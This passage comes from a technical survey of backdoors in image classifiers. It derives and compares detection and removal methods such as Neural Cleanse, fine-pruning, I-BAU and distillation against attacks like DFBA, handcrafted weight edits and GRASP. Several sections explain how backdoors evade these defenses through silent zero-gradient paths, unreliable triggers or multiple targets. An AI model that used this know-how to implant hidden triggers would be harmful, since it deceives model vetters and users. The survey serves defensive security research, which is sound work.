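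Xie and colleagues also tried seven harder cases, including backdoors that depend on the model's ordinary abilities. The most damaging was a trigger adjusted to avoid activating the backdoor expert. It reduced the AUC to 0.87 but worked on only 73.5% of images even without a defense. None of the seven involved an attacker who edited the weights to evade BaDExpert.

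## Searching for the trigger: Neural Cleanse and its successors

A vetter who has no triggered examples can try to produce some with trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to one class. The search needs only the model and some clean images. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach, and many later methods build on it. Trigger inversion finds many backdoors that come from poisoned training, but it does worse on implanted trojans. It appears to detect handcrafted backdoors with small triggers, but it missed every DFBA model that Cao and colleagues tested it on.

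### Measuring the smallest patch for each class

Neural Cleanse estimates the smallest patch that makes a model assign every image to a given class. It repeats this for each class, then looks for one whose patch is unusually small. For a clean digit classifier to read every image as a 4, the patch has to cover or redraw much of the digit. If the model has a backdoor for class 4, a copy of the trigger is enough.

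For a candidate class t, the search adjusts a mask m and a pattern Δ, which combine with each clean image x in the usual way: x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ. It looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x')) + c·|m|

over the clean images. The first term is large when the model f does not assign x' to class t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so a patch that fully replaces 16 pixels has size 16, and c sets the price of each extra pixel. Wang and colleagues adjust c during the search so that the final patch converts more than 99% of the images. The optimiser follows gradients, as in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the patch changes.

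Repeating the search for every class gives a list of mask sizes. Wang and colleagues take the median of the list and work out how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the mask sizes follow a bell curve, the constant 1.4826 makes the index roughly the number of standard deviations between a class's mask size and the median. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

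Suppose a ten-class model has mask sizes of 15, 50, 52, 54, 58, 62, 66, 68, 70 and 75. The median is 60 and the MAD is 8, so the denominator is 11.9. The class at 15 has an index of 45/11.9 = 3.8, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The class at 50 has an index of 0.8 and passes. Neural Cleanse would flag any mask smaller than about 36 pixels. Using medians matters because an infected class distorts the mean and standard deviation, which would give the class at 15 an index of only 2.6.

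Wang and colleagues tried the method on six models with backdoors from poisoned training. Four used BadNets, and two were face recognisers that the inventors of TrojNN had supplied. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The reconstructed triggers were smaller than the real ones:

| Model | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
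| MNIST, BadNets | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 25 | 23 |
| Celebrity faces, BadNets | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, TrojNN square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, TrojNN watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

The reconstructed patch for the BadNets models appeared in the same place as the trigger and looked roughly like it. The patch for the TrojNN models appeared elsewhere and looked different, but it set off the same backdoor. The search can therefore succeed by finding any small pattern that sets off the backdoor, even if it isn't the attacker's trigger, and poisoned models often respond to many such patterns.

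Neural Cleanse also flagged 23 uninfected people among the 1,283 in the backdoored YouTube model. If scores followed a bell curve, about 2% of uninfected classes would fall below the cut-off by chance, so some false alarms are likely in models with many classes. The search is also slow for such models. It took about 15 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for the YouTube model, although dropping unpromising classes early cut the total to 1.3 hours.

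Inversion has also done well in larger trials. Reese and colleagues report that it reached acceptable scores in more than half of the TrojAI rounds, but that it needs careful tuning and can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same class.

### Large triggers and unreliable triggers

The attacker's trigger is a patch that converts nearly every image, so the smallest such patch can't be larger than the trigger. This guarantees a small mask only if the trigger is small.

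Hong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on handcrafted backdoors in fully connected MNIST networks. They used checkerboard triggers of various sizes and ran the defense five times on each model, keeping its original settings. With triggers larger than 12 × 12 pixels, it detected the backdoor at most 10% of the time, while the attack success rate stayed above 98%.

A 12 × 12 trigger covers 18% of an MNIST image, and Wang and colleagues had found the same limit for poisoned MNIST models. Their method stopped working on traffic signs for triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, but still worked on YouTube faces at 39%. The result for large handcrafted triggers is therefore evidence about trigger size and very little evidence about editing weights. Large patches are a particular problem with digits. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) found that a 10 × 10 patch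 can practically rewrite an MNIST digit, so even clean models have patches that succeed on nearly every image.

Hong and colleagues' other method was to make the trigger less reliable. With an 8 × 8 trigger, lowering the attack success rate to 93% reduced detection to 0%. This could work because a trigger that converts 93% of images misses the 99% target. The optimiser then needs more pixels to convert most of the remaining images without relying on the backdoor, so the patch that Neural Cleanse returns can be larger than the trigger.

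This evasion makes the attack less successful, especially when the trigger is small. For a 4 × 4 trigger, Hong and colleagues report a 46% reduction in attack success. A vetter could also lower the success rate that the search aims for. Wang and colleagues found that the exact rate made little difference to detection on their poisoned models, so a search that aimed for 90% might catch this backdoor and still catch ordinary ones. An attacker who poisons training data instead of editing weights could also make a trigger unreliable, by leaving the correct label on some of the triggered images.

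### More than one target class

The anomaly index compares classes with one another, so it works only if most of them are clean. If seven of the ten masks in the earlier example had a size of about 15, the median would also be about 15, and the three clean classes would be the unusual ones. Neural Cleanse would not flag them because their masks are large. Wang and colleagues could detect separate backdoors in up to three of the ten MNIST classes, and detection on traffic signs became very difficult with more than eight of 43 classes infected. The search still recovered a working trigger for each infected class, so a vetter who looked at the patches could notice something wrong even when the comparison failed.

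The standard search can also miss backdoors that depend on an image's original class. In an all-to-all backdoor that turns each digit into the next one up, the trigger turns 3s into 4s but doesn't turn 7s into 4s, so no small patch sends every image to the same class. Searching each pair of original and target classes separately might expose the backdoor, because only ten of the 90 pairs would have a small patch.

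Neural Cleanse's standard search does badly on backdoors limited to one original class. In figures compiled by Popovic and colleagues, it detected 75–100% of models with a patch trigger that worked on every class, depending on the dataset, but only 0–23% of models whose trigger worked on a single class. Wang and colleagues tried searching each pair of original and target classes on an MNIST model whose trigger affected only one original class. This worked, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes. All of these backdoors were introduced through training.

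An attacker who edits weights could easily do the same. Hong and colleagues note that changing the target of a handcrafted backdoor only requires strengthening the connections to a different output. With DFBA, an attacker could build a separate path for each of ten classes using ten neurons per layer. But both papers tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors with a single target, so the only advantage over poisoned training so far is convenience.

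### Why a silent path gives no gradient

Neural Cleanse also needs a slope to follow. If a patch is slightly wrong, the gradient must show which changes would bring it closer to something that sets off the backdoor. DFBA removes this slope, and the reason follows from the formula for its switch:

s(x) = ReLU(z), where z = λ + Σ wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)

The ReLU has a slope of 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which gives

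∂s/∂xₙ = wₙ if z > 0
∂s/∂xₙ = 0 if z < 0

In simplified form, the target class's score is H(x) + G·s(x), where H is the score from the rest of the network and G is the total amplification along the path (1,000 if the path turns 0.1 into 100). When z is negative, the gradient of s is zero, so the G·s term adds nothing to the score's gradient, however large G is. The gradient is then the same as that of a model without a backdoor.

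The four-pixel trigger from the earlier example shows the effect. Its values were 1, 0, 1, 1, the switch's weights were 0.6, −0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and λ was 0.1. A mid-grey patch has a weighted mismatch of 1.2, so z = −1.1 and the switch outputs 0. Brightening the first pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the patch closer to the trigger and raises z to −1.04. The switch still outputs 0, so it passes no change to later layers. Once z becomes positive, the slope of the target's score with respect to that pixel jumps to 0.6 × 1,000 = 600.

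Neural Cleanse changes the mask and pattern instead of the image, but this makes no difference. By the chain rule,

∂loss/∂Δₙ = mₙ · ∂loss/∂x'ₙ
∂loss/∂mₙ = (Δₙ − xₙ) · ∂loss/∂x'ₙ

and the size penalty adds a constant to the second line. Both expressions multiply the gradient at the patched image by something that doesn't depend on the model's weights. If the switch is off for every patched image, the optimiser takes exactly the same step on the backdoored model as on the same model with the path deleted. It continues to do so until a patch happens to come within λ of the trigger. If that never happens, the two models end up with identical masks and identical anomaly indices.

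This follows from the equivalence theorem of Cao and colleagues. The theorem doesn't rule out a search succeeding by chance, because a candidate patch might activate the path even though no clean image does, but gradients don't guide the search toward such a patch.

### Results for DFBA and for small handcrafted triggers

Cao and colleagues trained five clean MNIST classifiers, inserted DFBA into each and ran the published Neural Cleanse code with the full training set. Neural Cleanse detected none of the five backdoors. This is a small sample, and a method with a true detection rate of 20% would still miss all five about a third of the time. But the result is more convincing than the count alone suggests because it matches what the derivation predicts.

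Trigger size can't explain why Neural Cleanse misses DFBA's backdoors. DFBA's default trigger is 4 × 4 pixels, about 2% of an MNIST image, and Neural Cleanse found BadNets triggers of that size. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which compares the traces that different attacks leave, points out that a DFBA trigger of fixed size covers a smaller share of a larger image.

Cao and colleagues also tested the DFBA variant in which clean images weakly activate the path, and Neural Cleanse again detected none of five models. The zero-gradient argument doesn't apply to that variant, so something else must explain the result.

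Handcrafted backdoors with small triggers seem much easier to find. Cao and colleagues put Neural Cleanse's detection rate for them at 100%, a figure they read from a graph in Hong and colleagues' paper, whose MNIST setting they had copied, rather than measuring it. Hong and colleagues' paper, which also shows how to evade Neural Cleanse, therefore contains evidence that the method can detect an implanted backdoor if the trigger is small and reliable.

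The difference between the two attacks probably comes from how rarely their neurons activate on clean images. With a guard bias one standard deviation above the average, about 16% of clean images still activate a given neuron on the handcrafted path. Those images have a non-zero gradient through that neuron, and Neural Cleanse combines the gradients from many images. The handcrafted filters also respond more strongly as a patch becomes more like the trigger, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow.

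Neural Cleanse also failed on the data-free transformer implant of Shen and colleagues, but in a different way. In one test it gave its highest index, 3.05, to "pencil sharpener", which was not the target. The patch it found for that class worked on only 0.03% of images, and its patch for the true target worked on none, even though the search was limited to patches of about the right size. A vetter who looked only at the index would have rejected this model, but for a reason unrelated to its backdoor. An index above 2 is weak evidence of a backdoor when a model has 1,000 classes and the patches don't work.

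### Poisoned training can also produce a narrow trigger

An attacker who poisons training data can produce a peak almost as steep as DFBA's. In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues define a trigger's effective radius as the smallest change to the trigger that stops it working, averaged over many images. They measured it for ten published attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that Neural Cleanse was better at detecting attacks with a larger radius. The radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in Neural Cleanse's AUC.

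Zhu and colleagues' own attack, GRASP, shrinks the radius. The attacker poisons the data as usual, by adding the trigger to images and giving them the target label, but also includes some correctly labeled images in which random noise distorts the trigger. The model learns to respond only to a nearly exact copy of the trigger. In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 6% of the training set and added one noisy image for every ten poisoned ones. The table gives the AUC of four inversion methods against BadNets on CIFAR-10. TABOR, K-Arm and Pixel came after Neural Cleanse and also search by gradient.

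| Inversion method | BadNets | BadNets with GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.799 | 0.547 |
| TABOR | 0.840 | 0.561 |
| K-Arm | 0.853 | 0.601 |
| Pixel | 0.918 | 0.802 |

GRASP made Neural Cleanse little better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues tried cutting the optimiser's steps to a tenth of their usual size or less, so that it wouldn't jump over the narrow region where the trigger works, but the AUC stayed at about 0.55. Pixel, however, still ranked a backdoored model above a clean one about 80% of the time.

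Backdoors planted through training can therefore evade trigger inversion too. They defeat Neural Cleanse when they use large triggers, several targets or triggers limited to one class, and GRASP does so with a small trigger and a single target. Editing the weights directly gives the attacker more precise control. GRASP influences the slope only through the training data, so the result depends on the optimiser. With DFBA, the attacker chooses the tolerance λ, beyond which the backdoor's contribution to the gradient is exactly zero.

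### Later gradient searches

Several newer methods do not assume that a trigger is a small patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that earlier searches miss triggers such as a change in an image's style, because they limit only the number of altered pixels. Their method, FeatureRE, constrains the model's internal activations instead. UNICORN extends the idea to a single framework for different kinds of trigger.

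BTI-DBF begins with the model's ordinary behaviour. *BAN* (2024) describes its two steps. Let g(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer and let m be a mask over those activations, not over pixels. The first step looks for the mask that minimises

loss(y, m·g(x)) − loss(y, (1 − m)·g(x))

where y is the correct class and each loss comes from passing the masked activations to the output layer. A good mask keeps the activations that the model needs for correct answers and leaves out the rest, which might belong to a backdoor. The second step trains a generator to alter images so that the needed activations stay about the same while the others change as much as possible. The altered images are candidate triggered examples.

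According to *BAN*, the formula in the first step doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the mask can fill up with ones and leave no activations to suspect. *BAN* adds a correction that fixed this problem in its tests.

BTI-DBF's results on trained backdoors are uneven. In *REFINE* (2025), it recovered the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, but for Blended it produced something very different from the real trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested it on a faint pattern that covers the whole image. The images BTI-DBF altered were spread almost evenly across the classes, so it had found no trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) used a similar mask to separate ordinary activations from suspicious ones. The separation was clear for three attacks and much weaker for four others, which were also harder to defend against.

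Neural Cleanse was the only inversion method that Hong and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used, so their papers don't show how these newer searches would perform. DFBA's structure suggests that they would do no better than Neural Cleanse. On a clean image, the path's neuron in the last hidden layer outputs 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any mask value, so BTI-DBF's first step can't determine whether that neuron is suspicious. Its second step then follows gradients through a silent path. The same problem applies to any gradient-based search that starts from clean images, however it represents the trigger. The handcrafted backdoor is only approximately silent, so it might be easier to find.

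### Searching without gradients

DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, searches for a trigger without gradients, using only the model's output probabilities and a few clean images, 32 in most of the tests. The vetter chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch or a faint overlay, and the search, called simulated annealing, starts from a random example of that type. At each step it makes a small random change, such as altering a pixel or moving the patch, and keeps the change if the trigger works better. It also accepts some changes that make the trigger worse, many at first and fewer later, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a weak trigger.

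The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search because a small improvement may not change the model's answer on any of the 32 images. Popovic and colleagues therefore compute, for each image, the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. They pass the difference through an S-shaped curve and average the results. This score rises as the target class's probability increases relative to its closest competitor's, even before any answer changes.

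DeBackdoor judges each class by how well its best trigger works, without comparing trigger sizes, so it can handle several infected classes. It detected 88–100% of the models whose patch trigger worked on a single class, compared with 0–23% for Neural Cleanse. It also achieved an AUC of 1.00 on LIRA, an attack that adds different faint noise to each image, which means it ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. But all-to-one LIRA models on CIFAR-10 scored 75% on average, compared with 16% for clean models, so the usual cut-off of 95% would have missed a typical backdoored model. Someone vetting a single model has no others to rank it against and must rely on the cut-off.

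Popovic and colleagues allow for an attacker who edits parameters, but their eight test attacks include neither the handcrafted backdoor nor DFBA. Searching without gradients would not solve the main difficulty with DFBA, which is that DeBackdoor's score doesn't improve as a patch approaches the trigger. While the switch is off, the model's probabilities are the same as they would be without the path, so the search can find the trigger only by chance. For a 4 × 4 trigger with λ = 1 and weights of size 1, a random patch activates the switch with probability 1/16!, so the usual 10,000 steps would have roughly a one in two billion chance of activating it. Simulated annealing reaches the best solution only if it runs for enough steps.

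A search tailored to DFBA could do far better, because every pixel in DFBA's standard trigger has either the lowest or the highest allowed value. A 4 × 4 greyscale trigger is therefore one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 black-and-white patterns, and a vetter who knew the trigger's size could try them all. A colour trigger of the same size has 48 values and about 280 trillion possible patterns, which is too many to try.

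The vetter also has the weights, which are much more informative. The gradient disappears only after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the slope of z with respect to each pixel is wₙ, so the signs of the switch's weights reveal the trigger. For each filter in the first layer, the vetter could make a patch that is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative, then check whether the patch forces images into one class. The small convolutional network that Cao and colleagues used for MNIST has 16 such filters, so 16 patches would be enough. This follows from DFBA's formula and has not been shown by experiment. An attacker who expected the test could make the backdoor depend on several neurons at once, much as the transformer implant can require two of its three patches.

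## Removing a backdoor by pruning and fine-tuning

A vetter who can't find a trigger can still try to remove any backdoor the model may have. Pruning deletes neurons that seem to do nothing useful, and fine-tuning on clean data may overwrite the backdoor. But without the trigger, the vetter can't measure the attack success rate afterwards, so confidence in the result depends on the method's assumptions.

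### How fine-pruning works

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, combine the two treatments:

1. Run clean samples through the model and record the average activation of each filter in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the quietest filter, measure accuracy on the clean samples, and repeat with the next quietest.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, about 4% in their tests.
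4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

The method assumes that a learned backdoor uses neurons that are idle on clean data. This is plausible for poisoned training, because a network with spare neurons can use them to respond to the trigger without disturbing its ordinary task. In the models that Liu and colleagues tested, the first deletions affected neither accuracy nor the backdoor. Later deletions disabled the backdoor, typically after 68–82% of the filters were gone, and accuracy started to fall only after that. Someone vetting a model can't see when the backdoor stops working, so the rule for when to stop pruning is based on accuracy.

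| Backdoor from poisoned training | Attack success, no defense | After fine-tuning only | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign attack is harder to suppress because any wrong answer counted as a success. According to Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning alone gave weak results because neurons that clean data doesn't activate receive no gradient.

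Liu and colleagues also built an attack that puts the backdoor in the neurons the ordinary task uses. Suppressing this backdoor by pruning alone reduced the speech recogniser's accuracy by 55%. Fine-pruning still reduced attack success to 0%, because clean data activated the backdoor's neurons and fine-tuning could change them. In principle, the backdoor is vulnerable in either kind of neuron, since pruning removes those that are inactive on clean data and fine-tuning changes those that are active. They allow for an attacker who sets weights by hand, but they tested only trained backdoors.

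Many backdoors trained in through poisoned data also survive fine-pruning. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a defense as successful if it cuts attack success below 15%. By that standard, fine-pruning succeeded in only 4 of the 16 settings in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results. An implant that survives fine-pruning is therefore not necessarily harder to remove than a modern poisoned backdoor.

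### Pruning the handcrafted backdoor

Hong and colleagues designed the handcrafted backdoor to survive pruning. They avoided filters with low activations on clean images. After inserting a filter, they checked whether pruning would remove it, and chose another if so. The table compares attack success before pruning with attack success after pruning had lowered clean accuracy by 5%.

| Data and trigger | Poisoned, before | Poisoned, after | Handcrafted, before | Handcrafted, after |
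|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), checkerboard | 96% | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| House numbers (SVHN), random pattern | 98% | 80% | 99% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 98% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 99% | 96% | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 100% | 98% | 100% | 81% |

The handcrafted backdoor remained usable in every case, but it outperformed poisoned training only on the house-number dataset. On CIFAR-10 it did worse with all four triggers, by 5 to 17 points. The results may differ because Hong and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 models' filters unedited, so the backdoor relied on filters they had not chosen for resistance to pruning.

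### Pruning DFBA

Standard DFBA fits the assumption behind fine-pruning almost perfectly. Its backdoor neurons are among the least active in their layers, and deleting any one of them breaks the backdoor path without changing the model's predictions on images that don't activate the switch. A vetter could therefore remove the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy by deleting every neuron that never activates on the clean samples.

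Cao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. To evade fine-pruning, they used the variant that clean images weakly activate. On MNIST, its success rate stayed high as they pruned up to 28% of the neurons. It also stayed high when they pruned until accuracy fell by 5% and then fine-tuned for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The handcrafted backdoor weakened under the same treatment. On CIFAR-10, the success rates after fine-pruning were 100% for DFBA and 84% for the handcrafted backdoor.

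A vetter could also delete only the first-layer neurons that are always silent. A disguised backdoor, whose switch was more active on clean images than many ordinary filters were, evaded this check on CIFAR-10. The backdoor still worked on every triggered image, and the disguise lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The evidence that DFBA survives pruning therefore comes from versions altered for that purpose. Fine-tuning should in principle be able to reach these versions. In Cao and colleagues' tests it did not remove them, so the attacker's dilemma is weaker in practice than the argument suggests. (Lipschitz pruning, which selects neurons by how strongly they can amplify a signal, does not depend on silence.)

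### Why fine-tuning leaves a silent path unchanged

Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For DFBA, write the switch as s₁ = ReLU(z₁), with z₁ = Σ wₙxₙ + b. Each later neuron on the path is sₗ = ReLU(zₗ), with zₗ = γₗsₗ₋₁, where γₗ is its amplifying weight. If the last of these neurons is s and its weight to class k is vₖ, the score for class k is

yₖ = Hₖ + vₖs

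where Hₖ comes from the rest of the network. The chain rule gives the gradients for one image:

∂loss/∂wₙ = ∂loss/∂s₁ · ReLU′(z₁) · xₙ
∂loss/∂γₗ = ∂loss/∂sₗ · ReLU′(zₗ) · sₗ₋₁
∂loss/∂vₖ = ∂loss/∂yₖ · s

If an image leaves the switch off, z₁ is negative and the slope ReLU′(z₁) is 0, so the first gradient is zero. The switch and every later neuron on the path then output 0, which makes the second and third gradients zero. The gradient for b is the first gradient without xₙ, so it is also zero. If every image in the fine-tuning set leaves the switch off, the average gradient is zero, and the path's weights don't change however many epochs the vetter runs.

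The later neurons receive exactly 0, where the ReLU has no defined slope. Standard software uses a slope of 0 there, which also keeps these neurons' biases and unused incoming weights fixed.

Cao and colleagues prove this result under the same condition on the images. The proof also requires that the path take no input from the rest of the network, which DFBA ensures by setting the connecting weights to zero. Fine-tuning can therefore change the rest of the network without switching the path on or off. It may even train other neurons to perform the functions of those the attacker overwrote.

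### Five epochs and fifty epochs

Some clean images weakly activate the handcrafted path, so they supply a gradient that fine-tuning can use to change it. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the entire test set for five epochs, which was too few to remove either kind of backdoor. Attack success afterwards was 88–100% for handcrafted models and 82–100% for poisoned ones. In twelve comparisons, the handcrafted backdoor had higher attack success in nine, by at most six points, tied in two and had lower success in one.

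Cao and colleagues fine-tuned for longer, running 50 epochs on the whole MNIST training set, which is more data than most vetters would have. DFBA's success rate stayed high, but the handcrafted backdoor's fell as training went on. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, DFBA's success rate after fine-tuning was 100% and the handcrafted backdoor's was 88%. DFBA is their own attack, and they may not have tuned the rival as carefully as its inventors did. Still, the direction of the result is what we would expect from the gradients when a backdoor's path is only mostly silent. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that Sparse Backdoor also gave uneven results under fine-tuning.

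The derivation implies that no amount of fine-tuning will remove a backdoor whose path is exactly silent, if only the loss gradient changes the weights. Hong and colleagues write that fine-tuning always succeeds if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to training from scratch. That may be true of their own backdoor.

### Weight decay and images that open the path

In practice, something else often does change the weights. Many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With step size η and decay strength μ, the update is

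w ← w − η(∂loss/∂w + μw)

On a silent path the loss gradient is zero, so weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ημ at every step. Ordinary weights decay too, but the loss gradient restores the ones that help keep the loss low, while the backdoor's weights keep shrinking.

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and weight decay of μ = 0.0005, fine-tuning for 50 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes 19,550 steps and shrinks each silent weight to about 91% of its original value. In a four-layer DFBA path where every weight and bias decays, the signal falls from 100 to about 68, which is probably still enough to determine the answer. Momentum, which is commonly added to carry part of each step into the next, can make the decay about ten times faster, and the signal would then fall to about 2. With only 2,500 clean images, 50 epochs take 1,000 steps, and the signal would stay above 80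 even with momentum.

Some recipes exempt biases from decay, which matters more for DFBA. The four-pixel switch in the earlier example has a weighted sum of 1.5 on its trigger and a bias of −1.4, which leaves 0.1. If the weights shrink to 91% and the bias does not change, the total is about −0.04 and the trigger no longer works. Without momentum, this switch would fail after about 35 epochs on 50,000 images, or about 690 epochs on 2,500. These calculations follow from DFBA's formulas, ignore normalisation layers (which rescale signals between layers), and have not been checked by experiment. They still show that the claim "provably unremovable by fine-tuning" depends on the training recipe.

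The second omission is that some clean images can activate the path, such as the one Cao and colleagues found in Fashion-MNIST. If a vetter's fine-tuning set contained such an image with its correct label, the model would probably misclassify it and the path would receive a gradient. But a typical set of a few thousand images is unlikely to contain one.

Adding random noise to the weights doesn't require a gradient either. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this before fine-tuning, reasoning that enough noise must erase any backdoor. Hong and colleagues tried noise without fine-tuning. When the noise had reduced clean accuracy by 5%, the handcrafted backdoor still succeeded at least 98% of the time. When they instead clipped the largest weights until accuracy fell by the same amount, it succeeded at least 86% of the time. More noise followed by retraining might still remove the backdoor, since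 retraining could repair a larger loss of accuracy.

### Retraining with synthetic triggers

I-BAU tries to supply the missing triggered images. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, express the goal as

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is a pattern added to every clean image xᵢ, yᵢ is the image's correct label and C limits the pattern's size. The inner step searches for the single pattern that causes the most errors, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model classifies images correctly despite it. The two steps alternate. When I-BAU updates the weights, it also estimates how the worst pattern would change in response, which makes the process more stable than treating the steps separately.

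Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU doesn't search for a trigger class by class or assume that most classes are clean. It can work with as few as 100 clean samples. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker poisoned the training data.

The inner step starts from δ = 0 and follows gradients, so DFBA causes the same problem as in trigger inversion. If the pattern never opens the path, retraining on the altered images leaves the path's weights alone. Cao and colleagues report these results:

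| Model with DFBA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after I-BAU | Attack success after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 95.51% | 95.58% | 100% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.01% | 93.05% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.15% | 18.59% | 10% |

I-BAU left the CIFAR-10 classifier close to guessing, so the apparent removal of the backdoor is misleading. The same happened in other settings. The method also lowers accuracy elsewhere, though rarely by as much. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Peng and colleagues measured losses of roughly 10 to 16 points.

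A vetter who had the real trigger could do much better. Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels would activate the backdoor path and produce a large gradient through it. For standard DFBA, a vetter can read patches off the signs of the first-layer weights, and adding these patches to images might produce the triggered images needed.

### Purification methods from 2025 and 2026

Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, the method of Peng and colleagues, uses the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. It makes a copy of the suspect model and reorders the copy so that neurons in matching positions behave as differently as possible. It then uses clean data to train a curve of intermediate models between the two. If θ_A is the original's weights, θ_B the copy's and θ_M a set of weights learned from clean data, the curve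 is

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B

The defender takes the model at t = 0.4, which tends to have lost the backdoor and some accuracy. In a second stage, the defender realigns this model's neurons with the original's and trains another curve to recover accuracy. By default, the defender repeats the whole process three times.

The method reduced attack success to below 15% for every attack that Peng and colleagues tried on image classifiers. Accuracy usually dropped by two to five points on CIFAR-10 and by up to about nine on the 100-class ImageNet. The attacks they tried all poison data or manipulate training, and none edits finished weights directly. The method might still work on DFBA, because mixing two differently ordered networks changes a silent neuron's weights even when its gradient is zero, but this would have to be tested.

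The same distinction applies to other recent methods. D3, which Song, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, pushes the whole model away from its original weights, so it could move silent weights too. TSBD looks for weights that change when the defender makes the model unlearn clean data. A silent path wouldn't change during unlearning, so TSBD would probably miss it. These predictions are based on how the methods work, not on tests with implants.

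Some new methods target models that an attacker has fine-tuned. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left attack success above 83% for five of six attacks in one setting. The paper's method removes suspicious directions from the weights of an adapter, a small add-on to the main model, and reduced attack success to 0% using 64 clean samples. It edits only the adapter, so it would not remove an implant elsewhere in the model. Another idea is to insert a known backdoor and then unlearn it, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. When *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried this on a trained backdoor in a document-search model, only the known one disappeared.

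There is better reason to expect distillation, which trains a new network to copy the suspect model's outputs on clean data, to work against DFBA. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* reports that distillation typically removes backdoors with artificial triggers, though the paper's own attack, which uses patterns already common in clean images, still succeeded more than 96% of the time. The equivalence theorem gives a reason to expect distillation to remove standard DFBA backdoors. If no image used for distillation activates the backdoor path, a new network that starts from random weights can't learn the backdoor from the suspect model's outputs. The drawback is the amount of clean data needed to train an accurate network, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) finds that robust purification in general still depends on having enough clean data.

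### When accuracy recovers after fine-tuning

A backdoor can survive even if the model's accuracy falls during pruning and then returns to its starting point, or rises above it, during fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues saw the accuracy of some handcrafted models return to that of the original, unedited network while the backdoor still worked. They point out that an attacker could run this fine-tuning before releasing the model, so the vetter might never see the initial loss of accuracy.

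Fine-tuning can raise the accuracy of clean models too. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied defenses to matching pairs of models, one backdoored and one with at most ten poisoned images and no working backdoor. Some models in a popular benchmark had been trained without ever lowering the step size, which left them short of their full accuracy. On the clean versions of these models, fine-tuning and two related defenses raised accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When they corrected the schedule, the same defenses lowered accuracy by 0.78 points, so the earlier gain came from finishing the training.

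Average accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. In one case Song and colleagues report, D3 cut attack success to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points. They also cite studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone after repair remained dormant and later came back.

Recovered accuracy shows that the model still performs its ordinary task on data like the clean samples. It doesn't measure how the model responds to a trigger, so it should not make the vetter more confident that a backdoor is gone. Deleting neurons that never activate on clean samples is better evidence that a standard DFBA backdoor is gone, because it breaks the backdoor's path regardless of accuracy. But it doesn't rule out the variants whose neurons Cao and colleagues made active on clean images.

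## Classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models

A vetter can also collect many models, some clean and some backdoored, and train a classifier to tell them apart. This meta-classifier takes a whole model as input and estimates how likely that model is to have a backdoor. The vetter doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or where the backdoor is. The backdoored examples for the two designs covered here, MNTD and linear weight classification, came from poisoned training, so both designs rely on the suspect model resembling one that learned its backdoor from data.

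### MNTD: judging a model by its outputs

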